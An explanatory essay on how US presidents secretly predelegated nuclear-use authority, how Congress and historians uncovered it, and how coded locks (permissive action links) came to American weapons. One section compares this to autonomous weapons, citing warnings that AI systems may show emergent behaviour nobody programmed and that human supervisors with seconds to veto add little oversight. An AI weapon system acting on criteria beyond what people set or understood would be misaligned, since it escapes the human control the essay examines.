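# How democracies have delegated fast lethal decisions, and what that implies for autonomous weapons

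## What it means to delegate a lethal decision in advance

Leaders normally decide whether to use force when the occasion arises, but some attacks move too fast for that. A ballistic missile or a hijacked airliner may leave a government minutes to respond, and a missile skimming towards a ship may leave only seconds. So governments decide in advance who may fire, with which weapon and under what conditions. Predelegation is authority that a leader gives a subordinate in advance to use a weapon in stated circumstances without further approval. The practice is far older than nuclear weapons. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, recall that for centuries army and naval commanders set out with orders for situations in which nobody at home could reach them.

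Predelegation also makes it harder for voters, legislators and judges in a democracy to hold a leader to account. The leader decides before the event, based on a guess about what it will look like, and the decision has often been secret.

### Where the minutes go

Analysts have timed nuclear attack more closely than any other case. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, the former missile launch officer Bruce Blair (2019) laid out what would follow a Russian missile launch against the United States.

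| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | A satellite detects the heat of the rocket exhaust; warning teams report how confident they are that the threat is real |
| 4–9 | Officers notify the president and connect whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates, while ground radars confirm the attack |
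| 17–22 | The president gives an order and proves his or her identity; the Pentagon transmits the order; crews check it and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

The first warheads land 27 minutes after launch at the earliest. By Blair's count, detection, assessment and briefing take the first ten minutes, and sending and carrying out the order takes the last ten, which leaves seven for the decision. Other estimates of the decision time differ. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King’s Weapons*, reports an expert estimate of less than ten minutes, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time* puts the maximum at twelve. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three at best. Missiles from submarines near the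 coast would arrive in about 15 minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, before Blair's twenty minutes of procedure were over.

The seven-minute deadline applies to a president who wants to fire the silo-based missiles before losing them, or who doubts that anyone will be left to give the order later, but not to retaliation in general. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study Congress requested in its defence authorization act for 2019, found that the pressure comes mainly from the silo-based missiles, because they cannot be moved. Submarines on patrol would survive, and bombers could relocate given enough warning. In Blair's timeline, the American submarines begin to fire only at minute 35, after the first explosions. The Center for Arms Control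 and Non-Proliferation's *What ‘A House of Dynamite’ Gets Right and Wrong* (2025) adds that the pressure to "use or lose" the missiles arises only in a massive attack on the nuclear forces, not when a single missile is on its way.

### Three ways to gain time

A government that considers seven minutes too short to make a decision can let someone closer to the weapon decide, let a machine respond, or wait until after the attack to respond.

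Letting a subordinate decide is ordinary military practice. Commanders in the field follow rules of engagement, which state when and how they may use force, and they don't ask the head of government before returning fire. Chambers and colleagues describe nuclear weapons as the exception, because in nearly every other kind of operation a president sets objectives and leaves the execution to commanders. Predelegating nuclear decisions to commanders brings nuclear weapons closer to that normal pattern. It saves the minutes needed to find the president, brief them and receive a decision, and it still works if the president is dead.

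Feaver and Geers think the case for delegating in advance is much stronger for defensive weapons, such as the nuclear-tipped missiles once meant to destroy bombers. A defensive weapon is useful only for a very short time. Its unauthorized use would also be less likely to widen the war, since it would explode mostly in American and Canadian airspace rather than on enemy territory.

Automation saves more time because it also removes the minutes the subordinate spends thinking. Feaver and Geers argue that some automatic response is inevitable in computer network defence, because the damage is often complete before a commander can gather evidence. Governments have had the technical means to automate nuclear launch for decades but have held back. Peter Feaver (2017) told a Senate committee in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* that every generation of strategic leaders had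 understood a launch system without people to be "foolhardy in the extreme".

Strategists call the remaining course "riding out" an attack. It removes the danger of responding to a false alarm. Chambers and colleagues describe two false alarms in the American warning system, one in 1979, when it was running a test scenario of a Soviet attack, and one in 1980, caused by a faulty computer chip. In both cases officers recognised the error before it reached the president for a decision. In declassified records collected by the National Security Archive (2019), a witness recalled Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defence secretary, insisting that the United States would never launch on warning while he held office, even if it needed 10,000 missiles to be sure that enough survived.

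Later administrations were less categorical. A directive from President Reagan in the same collection made it policy not to rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but to leave Soviet planners uncertain whether the United States would do it. Chambers and colleagues also advised keeping the option to launch quickly, arguing that an adversary who cannot count on destroying the silo missiles is less likely to try. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher mentions a compromise in which the president would choose a response during the attack but order the military to carry it out at a set later hour. She doubts that the military would adopt it.

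Riding out an attack makes sense only if the response is retaliation and the means to retaliate will survive. A ship's crew trying to stop an incoming missile gains nothing by waiting for it to hit. For interception, either a person given authority in advance or a machine has to make the decision.

### Always and never

Leaders want a nuclear weapon to always work when they order its use and never work otherwise. Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma, because a measure that serves one demand can harm the other. An enemy that believes a first strike would leave the arsenal unusable has a reason to strike early. But a single accidental or unauthorized explosion could start the war that the arsenal exists to prevent. Giving authority to more commanders helps with "always" but raises the chance that one of them fires without permission or in confusion.

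Some designs avoid this conflict. Chambers and colleagues give the example of warheads built so that an accidental detonation at one point of their explosive does not set off a nuclear blast. That design reduced the risk of accidents and also made the weapons more effective militarily.

Two kinds of control bear on the dilemma. Release authority is the power to permit the use of a particular weapon. Use control consists of the devices and procedures that stop anyone from using the weapon without permission. The best-known device is the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. An officer may have the authority but not the code, or have the weapon and the code but not the authority. Predelegation meant for the worst case has to supply both the authority and the code. Feaver and Geers reason that a commander who must act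 when every link to the capital is down needs everything required to give a valid order, and that such a commander can also make an unauthorized order look valid to everyone below.

Feaver distinguishes assertive from delegative control by who holds this practical power. Narang (2020) lists the distinction among the standard ways of classifying nuclear command systems. Under assertive control, no weapon can be fired unless leaders act. Under delegative control, subordinates have the power to fire, and leaders depend on their obedience. Narang expects some states to shift their arrangements as a crisis unfolds, so a system that looks assertive in peacetime may be delegative by the time weapons might be used.

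One reason to predelegate is short warning. The other is fear of losing the leadership, which can apply even when there are hours to decide. If the president dies, the law names successors, but Feaver and Geers doubt that more than a handful of them would be ready to manage a nuclear war, and the same attack might kill or isolate many of them. Passing command down the military hierarchy instead would have a weak legal basis, and could leave several people acting as president at once when communications fail and return. Predelegation avoids both problems at almost no financial cost. The subordinate acts on the president's earlier order, and the president can take back control if communications are restored.

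There are strong reasons to resist delegation. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that when lower-level commanders can use nuclear weapons early in a crisis, nuclear use becomes more likely even if neither side has crossed the other's declared red lines. Much of the case for delegation also weakens once forces and communications can survive a first strike. Making them survivable is expensive, but it avoids handing the decision to lower-level commanders.

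### Civilian control and democratic oversight

Civilian control means that elected leaders and their appointees command the armed forces. Democratic oversight means that legislatures, courts, the press and voters check those leaders. A country can have a great deal of civilian control but little democratic oversight.

The American president has sole authority over the use of nuclear weapons. Knight-Boyle writes that President Truman reserved the decision for himself to keep it from the generals, because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" choosing when to drop an atomic bomb. A 1948 policy of the National Security Council, which advises the president, made the arrangement formal. *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that some might call the result maximum civilian control. Yet it involves no legislator, and Dumbacher notes that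 the president needs no approval from Congress even to use nuclear weapons first.

Predelegation can extend the same pattern. Feaver and Geers argue that it may reinforce civilian control, since a president can draw the conditions as tightly as he or she likes. They also point out that presidents are supposed to publish their delegations of authority in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, but never did so for nuclear weapons. Keeping the exact conditions secret makes it harder for an enemy to plan around them, but it also keeps them from Congress and the courts.

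When a lethal decision must be made within minutes, outsiders can only shape it beforehand, through the rules, the budget and the design of the weapons, or judge it afterwards. The Congressional Research Service reports that even people who disagree about sole authority agree that a president under attack would have no time to consult Congress. If seven minutes is too short for the defence secretary to reach a telephone, it is also too short for Congress to vote. Feaver credits members of Congress with pressing for permissive action links, an example of oversight in advance.

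### When the subordinate is a machine

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each use of force, and a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.

Setting the firing criteria of such a system resembles predelegation because both authorize a response to events that have not yet happened. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower approved instructions for his commanders that described a class of future events and authorized a response to all of them. An officer who switches a ship's defences to automatic does the same on a smaller scale. Both decisions depend on foresight, and Feaver and Geers stress how hard it is to prescribe the right action for scenarios that planners "can only dimly" imagine.

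Predelegation resembles the use of an autonomous weapon only until the moment of firing, because a commander with permission to fire must still decide whether to do so. Feaver and Geers judge that in most nuclear scenarios commanders would have had enough warning to deliberate. They could hold fire if something looked wrong. When a machine applies fixed criteria, the last human judgement is made by whoever wrote the criteria or switched the system on, perhaps long before it fires. The likely failures also differ. A commander may panic or exceed the authority given, whereas a machine may fire exactly as specified at something its designers never considered. The comparison has other weaknesses, above all the difference in how much harm a single mistake could do.

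Two complications blur the line. First, the criteria may not be written out anywhere. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns of "emergent" behaviour in AI systems, meaning outcomes that no one explicitly programmed. A leader who fields such a system has delegated on terms they cannot fully state. Second, a person in or on the loop may contribute very little. A supervisor with four seconds to veto an engagement has the formal power to stop it but little time to judge whether to do so. Shanahan, a retired air force general, describes automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, as a particular danger under stress and time pressure.

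### Four questions

Whether the subordinate is a general or a machine, four questions show how far democratic oversight reached a delegation:

1. Did anyone outside the executive know of the delegation while it was in force? Disclosure decades later informs historians and checks nobody.
2. Could they change it? A committee that hears of a policy in a secret briefing may have no practical means of altering it.
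3. Did they?
4. Did the change hold when speed mattered?

The last question is the hardest to answer, because practice can depart from a rule that is still formally in force. Feaver describes a "paradox of control": the more tightly superiors restrict subordinates, even to the point where they cannot do their jobs, the stronger the subordinates' incentive to get around the restrictions, possibly without their superiors' knowledge.

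## Eisenhower's secret instructions for using nuclear weapons without the president

Before 1956 no American officer could use a nuclear weapon without the president's explicit permission. The first exception was for air defence, where delegation was easiest to justify. In February 1955 a panel of scientists and engineers under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned President Eisenhower that there might be no time to ask him once warning systems had detected a bomber raid. The panel wanted nuclear warheads to become the main armament of American air defence, with "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads", according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), which presents research by the historian Christopher Bright. The panel thought the risk small because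 the warheads had a low yield, would explode at high altitude, and together would release about as much energy as a single strategic bomb.

Eisenhower agreed in two steps. In March 1956 he approved an extra sentence in the government's basic security policy, which reserved to the president any authorization "given in advance" to use nuclear weapons. The President and the Bomb, the historian Alex Wellerstein's online collection of such documents, describes the sentence as a hint of predelegation. In April Eisenhower signed the authorization for air defence. The air force declared its first nuclear air-to-air rocket, the Genie, ready for use on 1 January 1957.

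The government publicised these weapons. Five air force officers volunteered to stand beneath a Genie when it exploded 18,000 feet above Nevada. But the authority to fire them without asking the president was supposed to be secret, and General Earle Partridge, who commanded the continental air defences, revealed it. He told *U.S. News & World Report* in September 1957 that the president had approved the use of any weapon against hostile aircraft "without reference to anybody". Few people noticed until Jack Raymond of the *New York Times* cited the interview in October 1958. Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, demanded an explanation. He learned that the Pentagon had cleared the interview but later withdrawn permission to discuss the subject, and that Partridge had disregarded the withdrawal because it was unclear whether it covered his command. The Pentagon then issued more precise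 rules against talking to the press.

The public learned of this delegation while it was in force, and the only result was stricter secrecy. The episode also showed how easily an experienced commander could misread a loosely worded order. That autumn, Eisenhower was worried that commanders might misread a far broader set of instructions.

### Three years of drafting

Eisenhower's instructions began with an authorization that the White House circulated on 22 May 1957. It extended the principle of authorizing nuclear use in advance from air defence to nuclear emergencies in general. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (Wellerstein, 2020) describes a draft from that February that would have applied to a hostile attack almost anywhere. Under the draft, commanders could not use nuclear weapons against a minor attack or to defend minor forces. They had to use no more weapons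 than necessary, strike only military targets, and report to the president at once.

The State and Defense Departments then had to turn the guidelines into orders, and Eisenhower reviewed the drafts. The record of that review is public mainly because of William Burr, an analyst at the National Security Archive, a research institute that presses the government to declassify documents. Burr (2001) describes a meeting on 27 June 1958 at which Eisenhower objected that delegating authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". But he accepted that responding quickly might require more delegation.

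John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, thought the instructions were bound to leak to allied governments, which might then try to restrict American use of nuclear weapons or even expel American forces. In response, Eisenhower decided that only six or seven top commanders would see the text, and each would have to certify that he had shown it to nobody else. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* records that after one meeting on the draft, Eisenhower ordered only three copies of an amended version. The amendment also partly addressed Dulles's concern by barring commanders defending forces abroad from violating agreements with the host country.

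At another conference, on 19 December 1958, Eisenhower opposed letting a theatre commander pass the authority down, for example to the general in charge of the Seventh Army in Europe, without specific presidential approval. The following November he wrote to Thomas Gates, who had succeeded Quarles as deputy defence secretary, that the wording must not give the Pentagon or the commanders "license" to use nuclear weapons. He asked to approve any supplementary guidance himself, and he wanted Gates to meet the commanders in person and make sure they were of "one mind" about the "letter and spirit" of the instructions. Officials were still amending the master text on 12 May 1960.

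### What a commander could do

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, turned the master text into separate orders for each commander. The Office of the Historian has published the orders for Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles, as *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, with long passages removed. Certain commanders could use nuclear weapons when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or a successor, but only in "circumstances of grave necessity" and only until someone could reach the president. The commanders for Europe and the Atlantic also had this authority. The National Security Archive (2001) adds that the defence secretary could order retaliation if no one could reach the president or his successors.

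McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, gave the plainest account of the conditions. His *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* (1964) summarised an updated version of the instructions that Johnson had approved in March 1964 and regarded as essentially Eisenhower's.

| Emergency | What commanders could attack | Duty to reach the president first |
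|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States by air or through space | Military targets in the air | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack |
| Imminent missile attack on the United States from the sea | Military targets at sea or in the air | None, on the same condition |
| Nuclear attack on the United States that has already happened | The Soviet Union | Every effort |
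| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union itself | Every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" |

Commanders had the most freedom in the first two cases. Bundy attributed this to Eisenhower's belief that using nuclear weapons was much less serious when they would hit only military forces.

Eisenhower insisted that the commander know for a fact that a nuclear attack had occurred before retaliating. The Joint Chiefs assumed that the president would have roughly the same information as the Pentagon and would give the order himself, unless communications between them had become impossible. Their orders to the Atlantic commander, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, required him to prepare every possible communication channel in advance and try them all. He could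 assume that the United States had been attacked only after establishing that communication was impossible. Silence is weak evidence of a nuclear attack, but officials have withheld several pages, so it isn't clear what other checks he had to make. He also had to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets, which is not possible with a missile in flight.

The fourth case gave commanders the most latitude. They could not respond to "minor" incidents, but the instructions did not generally distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on major forces overseas. If Soviet-bloc armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, Burr points out, the American commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons. He had to try to reach the president only as long as trying did not endanger his command, and a general who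 was losing a battle could have decided quite early that it did. The restriction to "hostile forces" would not have spared civilians in a country as crowded as West Germany.

### Kennedy and Johnson keep the instructions

Kennedy learned the details on 19 January 1961, the day before he took office, when Eisenhower and his aide General Andrew Goodpaster showed him the book of advance authorizations. By the end of the month Bundy had warned him that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian attack could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, explains that Kennedy changed nothing because he did not want to go against a major military decision by the man who had commanded the D-Day landings.

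The instructions therefore stayed in force through the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Bright found that during the missile crisis, senior defence officials wanted to meet any bomber attack with conventional weapons only. They did not realise that the air defence plans and deployments relied on nuclear weapons, and so did not know what Eisenhower's 1956 delegation had come to mean in practice.

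Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, turned against predelegation soon afterwards. In January 1963 he told other officials that it was "not in the US interest", because a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) suggests that the Cuban missile crisis may have changed his mind, because the air force had blundered by test-firing a long-range missile during it. Yet in March 1964 McNamara recommended that Johnson approve the updated instructions.

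*U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) published a military aide's notes of Johnson's briefing that month, which show how loosely the participants treated the law of succession. If commanders could not find the president, the vice president would decide, and if he could not, McNamara would. There was no vice president at the time, so the plan gave the decision to McNamara, an appointee, instead of the legal successor, the Speaker of the House, who was an elected politician.

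### The 1964 campaign

The subject became an issue in the 1964 presidential campaign. At a press conference in October 1963, Senator Barry Goldwater, soon to be the Republican candidate, had proposed cutting American ground forces in Europe by at least a third and, to compensate, letting NATO commanders use tactical nuclear weapons in an emergency. He later said he had meant only NATO's supreme commander, but this did little to quiet his critics, especially after he called the smallest nuclear weapons "conventional". Republican rivals attacked him first, then Democrats. The Democrats declared in their platform that control must remain solely with the president, and one of their television advertisements cut from a little girl picking petals off a daisy to a nuclear explosion.

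In *Remarks in Seattle on the Control of Nuclear Weapons*, a speech on 16 September, Johnson (1964) said that responsibility for nuclear weapons "rests solely with the President", who controlled their use "in all foreseeable circumstances". Their release, he said, "would come by Presidential decision alone". Yet six months earlier he had signed instructions for circumstances in which he could not make that decision. A lawyer might argue that a president who issues instructions in advance has already decided, but no ordinary listener would have understood the speech that way.

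Within days, *Time* magazine's *The Fear & the Facts* (1964) contradicted Johnson. It said that Goldwater wanted the president to delegate and Johnson gave the impression that he could not and would not, but "he already does", as had Eisenhower and Kennedy. It reported that the commanders of NATO and of North American air defence both had contingency authority, and that General Lauris Norstad, a former NATO commander, had never doubted that he could use his tactical weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe during the Cuban crisis. Goldwater's supporters began citing such articles. The Pentagon declined to comment, and *Nuclear Weapons in Campaign* (1964), in the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, remarked that the Pentagon seemed unwilling "to help either the Russians or Mr. Goldwater".

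Goldwater and Johnson disagreed much less than voters had reason to believe. In some respects Goldwater was asking for less than Johnson had already granted. He wanted one commander to have discretion over tactical weapons, while Johnson had given several commanders authority that extended to a strategic attack on the Soviet Union. Goldwater may have wanted looser conditions, though, since he objected to making the commander wait for the White House to confer.

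On 21 September Bundy and Johnson discussed the *Time* story by telephone, according to the catalogue entry for the LBJ Library's *Telephone conversation # 5630* (1964). Goldwater was about to meet Eisenhower, who knew the instructions existed, and Bundy suggested that Senator William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, respond after the meeting. The next day Bundy gave Johnson two choices in writing. Johnson could stand by the Seattle speech, which Bundy considered inaccurate and open "to the charge of deception", or he could say publicly that presidential instructions already existed for "very specialized contingencies". Bundy preferred the second.

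On 23 September Bundy followed up with the summary of the four emergencies. He pointed out that commanders had much more freedom in defensive cases, and suggested that this distinction might matter for "anything we say in the next few days". On the 24th he told Johnson that Goodpaster and General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, would see Eisenhower about the issue. In a call two days later, according to the LBJ Library's description, Bundy reported on Wheeler's meeting, and he and Johnson discussed repeating the Seattle statement. Johnson never corrected that statement.

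### "Furtherance"

The instructions had the code name "Furtherance" by 14 October 1968, when Johnson returned to them. His defence secretary, Clark Clifford, explained what they required if the president had been killed or could not be found. According to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968), an attack on the United States would bring "a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China", whichever was responsible and even if the attack was small or accidental. The plan also called for a nuclear response to a conventional attack.

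Clifford recommended three changes. Commanders would be able to limit their response and direct it at one country, they would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons, and the instructions would be divided into two documents. "This was dangerous," Walt Rostow, who had replaced Bundy as national security adviser, said of the existing orders. The Joint Chiefs agreed to the changes, and Johnson approved them the next day.

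Clifford's description is hard to reconcile with the earlier texts. In 1959 the Joint Chiefs had authorized retaliation against "the enemy identified as responsible", and Bundy's 1964 summary named only the Soviet Union. The most likely explanation is the war plan that commanders would have carried out. The first unified plan, adopted in 1960, prescribed a single massive attack on the whole communist bloc. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs estimated that carrying it out in full would kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China. General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, protested that it was "unfair" to include China if China had done nothing. Later versions let a president spare a country, but Burr infers that the 1964 instructions did not explicitly tell a commander acting alone to do so. A reader of Bundy's one-page summary could easily have thought the delegation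 was much narrower than it was.

Burr wonders why the change took until the last months of Johnson's presidency, even though McNamara had argued for more flexible plans for years. Officials had exchanged papers on the instructions throughout 1965–67. The new orders also set out how a commander's "personal authority" would pass to someone else if he was unavailable, the kind of onward delegation Eisenhower had been wary of. The pressure for the reform came from inside the executive branch. Senator Richard Russell joined the meeting that day, but Burr thinks he probably arrived after this item was over.

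### What Congress knew, and how the secret came out

A few members of Congress had some warning. *Time* reported that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for both houses, received written notice in 1957 of plans to let NATO's supreme commander use nuclear weapons in certain contingencies, such as a breakdown in communications. The notice covered one commander and came two years before the instructions took shape. Burr describes the State Department, the Pentagon and the White House drafting the instructions, and mentions no legislators.

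When Congress took up nuclear authority, its main concern was the president's own power. Senator Fulbright, whom Bundy had wanted to answer Goldwater, tried in 1972 to limit the first use of nuclear weapons by law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons* recounts. In 1975, a House subcommittee under Clement Zablocki commissioned a background study, the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to order the use of nuclear weapons*. The study touched on predelegation but drew on open sources, and *The President and the Bomb* advises treating its accounts with skepticism.

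Zablocki's subcommittee held its hearings the next year, and the House Committee on International Relations published them as *First use of nuclear weapons: preserving responsible control* (1976). Eisenhower's text, under which a general could have used nuclear weapons first against a conventional attack, was still secret, and so was the record of Johnson withdrawing that permission. Congress did not hold another hearing on the president's authority for more than four decades, according to WFDD's *Senate Panel Will Question Presidential Authority To Launch Nuclear Strike*. Feaver testified at the 2017 hearing.

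Historians had more success than Congress in uncovering the instructions. In 1983 David Rosenberg published what Burr calls perhaps the earliest reference to them, although the press had described parts of the arrangement in 1957, 1958 and 1964. Researchers began requesting the text in 1989, and the National Security Archive joined them in 1993. The first documents came out, heavily redacted, in March 1998. Later that year an interagency appeals panel released the full authorization of May 1957 and Bundy's summary. It released the instructions themselves in April 2001, more than forty years after Eisenhower approved them, and the notes of the 1968 meeting in November 2012, nine years after the Archive requested them.

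When the State Department's historians first published *Notes of Meeting* (1968), censorship had made it nearly useless. Readers could see Rostow call something dangerous, but officials had removed the eight lines explaining what it was. Even the 2001 release was incomplete, apparently because the Defense Department's representative objected that some passages related to war plans still in effect. Most of the 1964 instructions and of Johnson's 1968 revision remain secret.

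It is also unclear whether or when predelegation ended. Richard Nixon inherited Johnson's version, and nobody outside the government knows if he changed it. Blair's research indicates that predelegation continued at least into the late 1980s. In 1998 the White House refused to comment, but other sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*).

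### Prudence or loss of control

Burr has supported two readings of this record. When the National Security Archive published Bundy's summary in 1998, Burr stressed restraint. He wrote that the instructions did not give blanket permission and that presidents issued them partly to reduce the danger of a catastrophic exchange. A commander whose forces were under attack in Europe could fight back without automatically striking the Soviet Union. Eisenhower's long struggle over the wording fits this view of the instructions as a prudent measure under close civilian supervision.

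In 2001 Burr called the instructions one of the "deepest and riskiest" military secrets of the Cold War. He took up a question from the political scientist Peter Roman, whose article "Ike's Hair Trigger" had appeared in 1998, about why "civilian leaders willingly reduced their control on such a critical area" and accepted the added danger. Burr's partial answer is that Eisenhower trusted his commanders and did not believe Soviet leaders would choose their own destruction, so he could tolerate risks in orders he never expected anyone to use. Even so, NATO planned to use nuclear weapons early in a major European war.

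This does not explain why Kennedy and Johnson kept the instructions after their own advisers warned them. Kennedy's deference to Eisenhower is one reason, and secrecy may be another. Withdrawing the authority would have meant a quarrel with the military, and voters who did not know it existed could not blame a president for leaving it in place.

The 1968 meeting is the best evidence that civilian control did not make these orders safe. Three presidents and their staffs had supervised the orders, which still called for an attack on China in response to a Soviet action that might have been accidental. Civilians wrote the rules and later corrected them, but for years they missed a mistake that could have killed tens of millions of people.

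The case for hiding the delegation from voters is weaker than the case for the delegation itself. The government could have kept the exact conditions secret from an enemy without denying that the instructions existed. Bundy had offered Johnson a statement that would have admitted they existed but revealed none of their terms.

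## Locks on American nuclear weapons, and why some came late

Eisenhower's instructions determined which commanders could use nuclear weapons without asking the president, but did nothing to stop an officer who lacked that authority. In 1960 such an officer faced orders, guards and, on some missiles, a second key, but no American weapon had a lock that needed a code from outside the unit. The United States began work on coded locks for weapons in Europe in the early 1960s. Crews of its land-based Minuteman missiles could launch without receiving a real code until 1977, and its missile submarines had no coded control until 1997.

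### How the locks work

Permissive action links, the coded locks that control arming, are meant to keep weapons safe in transit and storage, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal. The earliest were mechanical combination locks with three digits, some of which blocked the space where a firing component had to go. Engineers then built electromechanical switches that took a four-digit code. Later versions take six or twelve digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

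The designers worried less about someone guessing the code than about someone wiring around the lock. They buried the locks deep inside the weapons and made later models fail permanently if anyone tampered with them. Weapons also have devices to prevent accidents, such as sensors that keep a warhead from arming until it has gone through the acceleration of a missile flight. Unlike those sensors, a coded lock will stop a crew that wants to fire its missile, as long as the crew doesn't have the code.

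Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, wrote in a memorandum attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) that any level of command could hold the numbers that open a lock. If the American officer guarding a weapon held them, the weapon would be as ready to use as one with no lock, and no safer from that officer. A lock therefore enforces whatever division of authority leaders have chosen, and an inspector who checks only that it is installed learns very little about that division. Once leaders send out the codes, the lock no longer restrains those who receive them. The War on the Rocks article gives this as one reason for considering unauthorized launch a greater danger after a first limited strike than before it.

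### The Joint Committee's tour of Europe

The pressure for locks came from Congress. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, had unusual powers over the executive. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) traces how those powers grew. A 1954 law required the Pentagon to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of everything it did with atomic energy. A 1958 amendment let the government share more nuclear information and equipment with allies, but gave Congress sixty days to veto each military agreement. To get the amendment passed, defence officials assured the committee that the nuclear parts of weapons would stay separate from the allied aircraft and missiles meant to carry them.

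In January 1960 NATO's supreme commander in Europe put the alliance's strike forces on "quick reaction alert". From that July, complete American weapons were aboard allied aircraft and missiles. The Thor missiles in Britain and the Jupiter missiles planned for Italy and Turkey used a "two-key" system, in which an allied officer held one key and an American held the other. Department of Defense historians wrote that American custody "hung by the thin thread" of a single key.

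The committee had not learned of these changes through the reports the law required. *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* gives an account by James Ramey, who worked for the committee. He said the committee heard officially about the two keys only after asking, and he complained that the Pentagon reported only matters it considered "significant", and only once it had made up its mind. Newspapers printed photographs of the two-key system after a press tour of a Thor base, while the Pentagon still classified the same information as secret.

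The law prohibited any foreign government from possessing an American nuclear weapon, but it did not use the executive branch's preferred word, "custody". NATO's military headquarters defined custody as enough American control that anyone without authority would have to use force to get at a weapon. It did not specify how much force, so a single armed guard was enough to meet the definition.

In November and December 1960 five members of the committee, led by Representative Chet Holifield, visited more than fifteen nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and John Foster, from the rival laboratory at Livermore, advised the committee on whether locks could help. In a story often told about the trip, the visitors found an allied aircraft on the runway with armed nuclear weapons aboard and a foreign pilot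 in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old American sentry with a carbine. When someone asked what he would do if the pilot tried to take off without permission, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

Holifield sent Kennedy a summary of the findings in a letter from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) dated 15 February. He warned the president of the risk of unauthorized use and accidental explosion under the "fictional" system of custody. The full report also called for protection against rifle fire, better communications and more people trained to dispose of damaged weapons. It accused the Pentagon and the State Department of failing to comply with the intent of the law, and said that if they wanted joint possession with allies, they should ask Congress to permit it openly.

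State Department officials suspected that the committee members had found what they hoped to find. The suspicion had some basis, since Ramey was writing about custody "fictions" before the trip. But the alert aircraft and their weapons were real, and the Pentagon had placed them there without telling the committee. The Department of Defense historians thought the report might have dealt the "decisive blow" to the military's hopes of controlling nuclear weapons, just after the military had won the right to hold them.

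### The Joint Chiefs object

The Joint Chiefs of Staff answered that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and that the weapons in Europe were already safe enough for their job. They put more weight on the weapons always working when ordered than on their never detonating by accident or without authorization, a trade-off known as the always/never dilemma.

The State Department took the other side in July 1961. Its lawyers welcomed a proposal for an "interlock" that would keep a weapon inactive until someone with the key released it, according to *Atomic Stockpiles* (Rizzuto and Kelly, 2018). They especially liked an electronic version that the president might operate from a distance, though they thought it was some years away. A paper by the Joint Chiefs alarmed them. It gave them the impression that units in the field would use their weapons "when and how they see fit",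 and that most commanders who thought they were under attack would fire almost automatically without waiting for the president.

Kennedy's advisers shared that fear, which was about Americans as well as allies. A review of NATO policy that spring recommended telling local commanders not to use nuclear weapons, even in self-defence, without explicit authority from the president or from someone to whom his authority had passed. The last phrase left room for the secret instructions to senior commanders.

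In May 1961 Kennedy stopped sending additional nuclear weapons to Europe for allied forces, but he resumed less than a year later. *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962) records the meeting on 1 May 1962 at which officials explained the decision to Holifield and other senior members of the committee. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, said that Europe had held about 500 warheads for allied forces and would have roughly 1,580 by July. Kennedy had given top priority to fitting locks, beginning with the Jupiters. But when Holifield asked, Gilpatric confirmed that the new warheads would go to Europe before the locks were ready.

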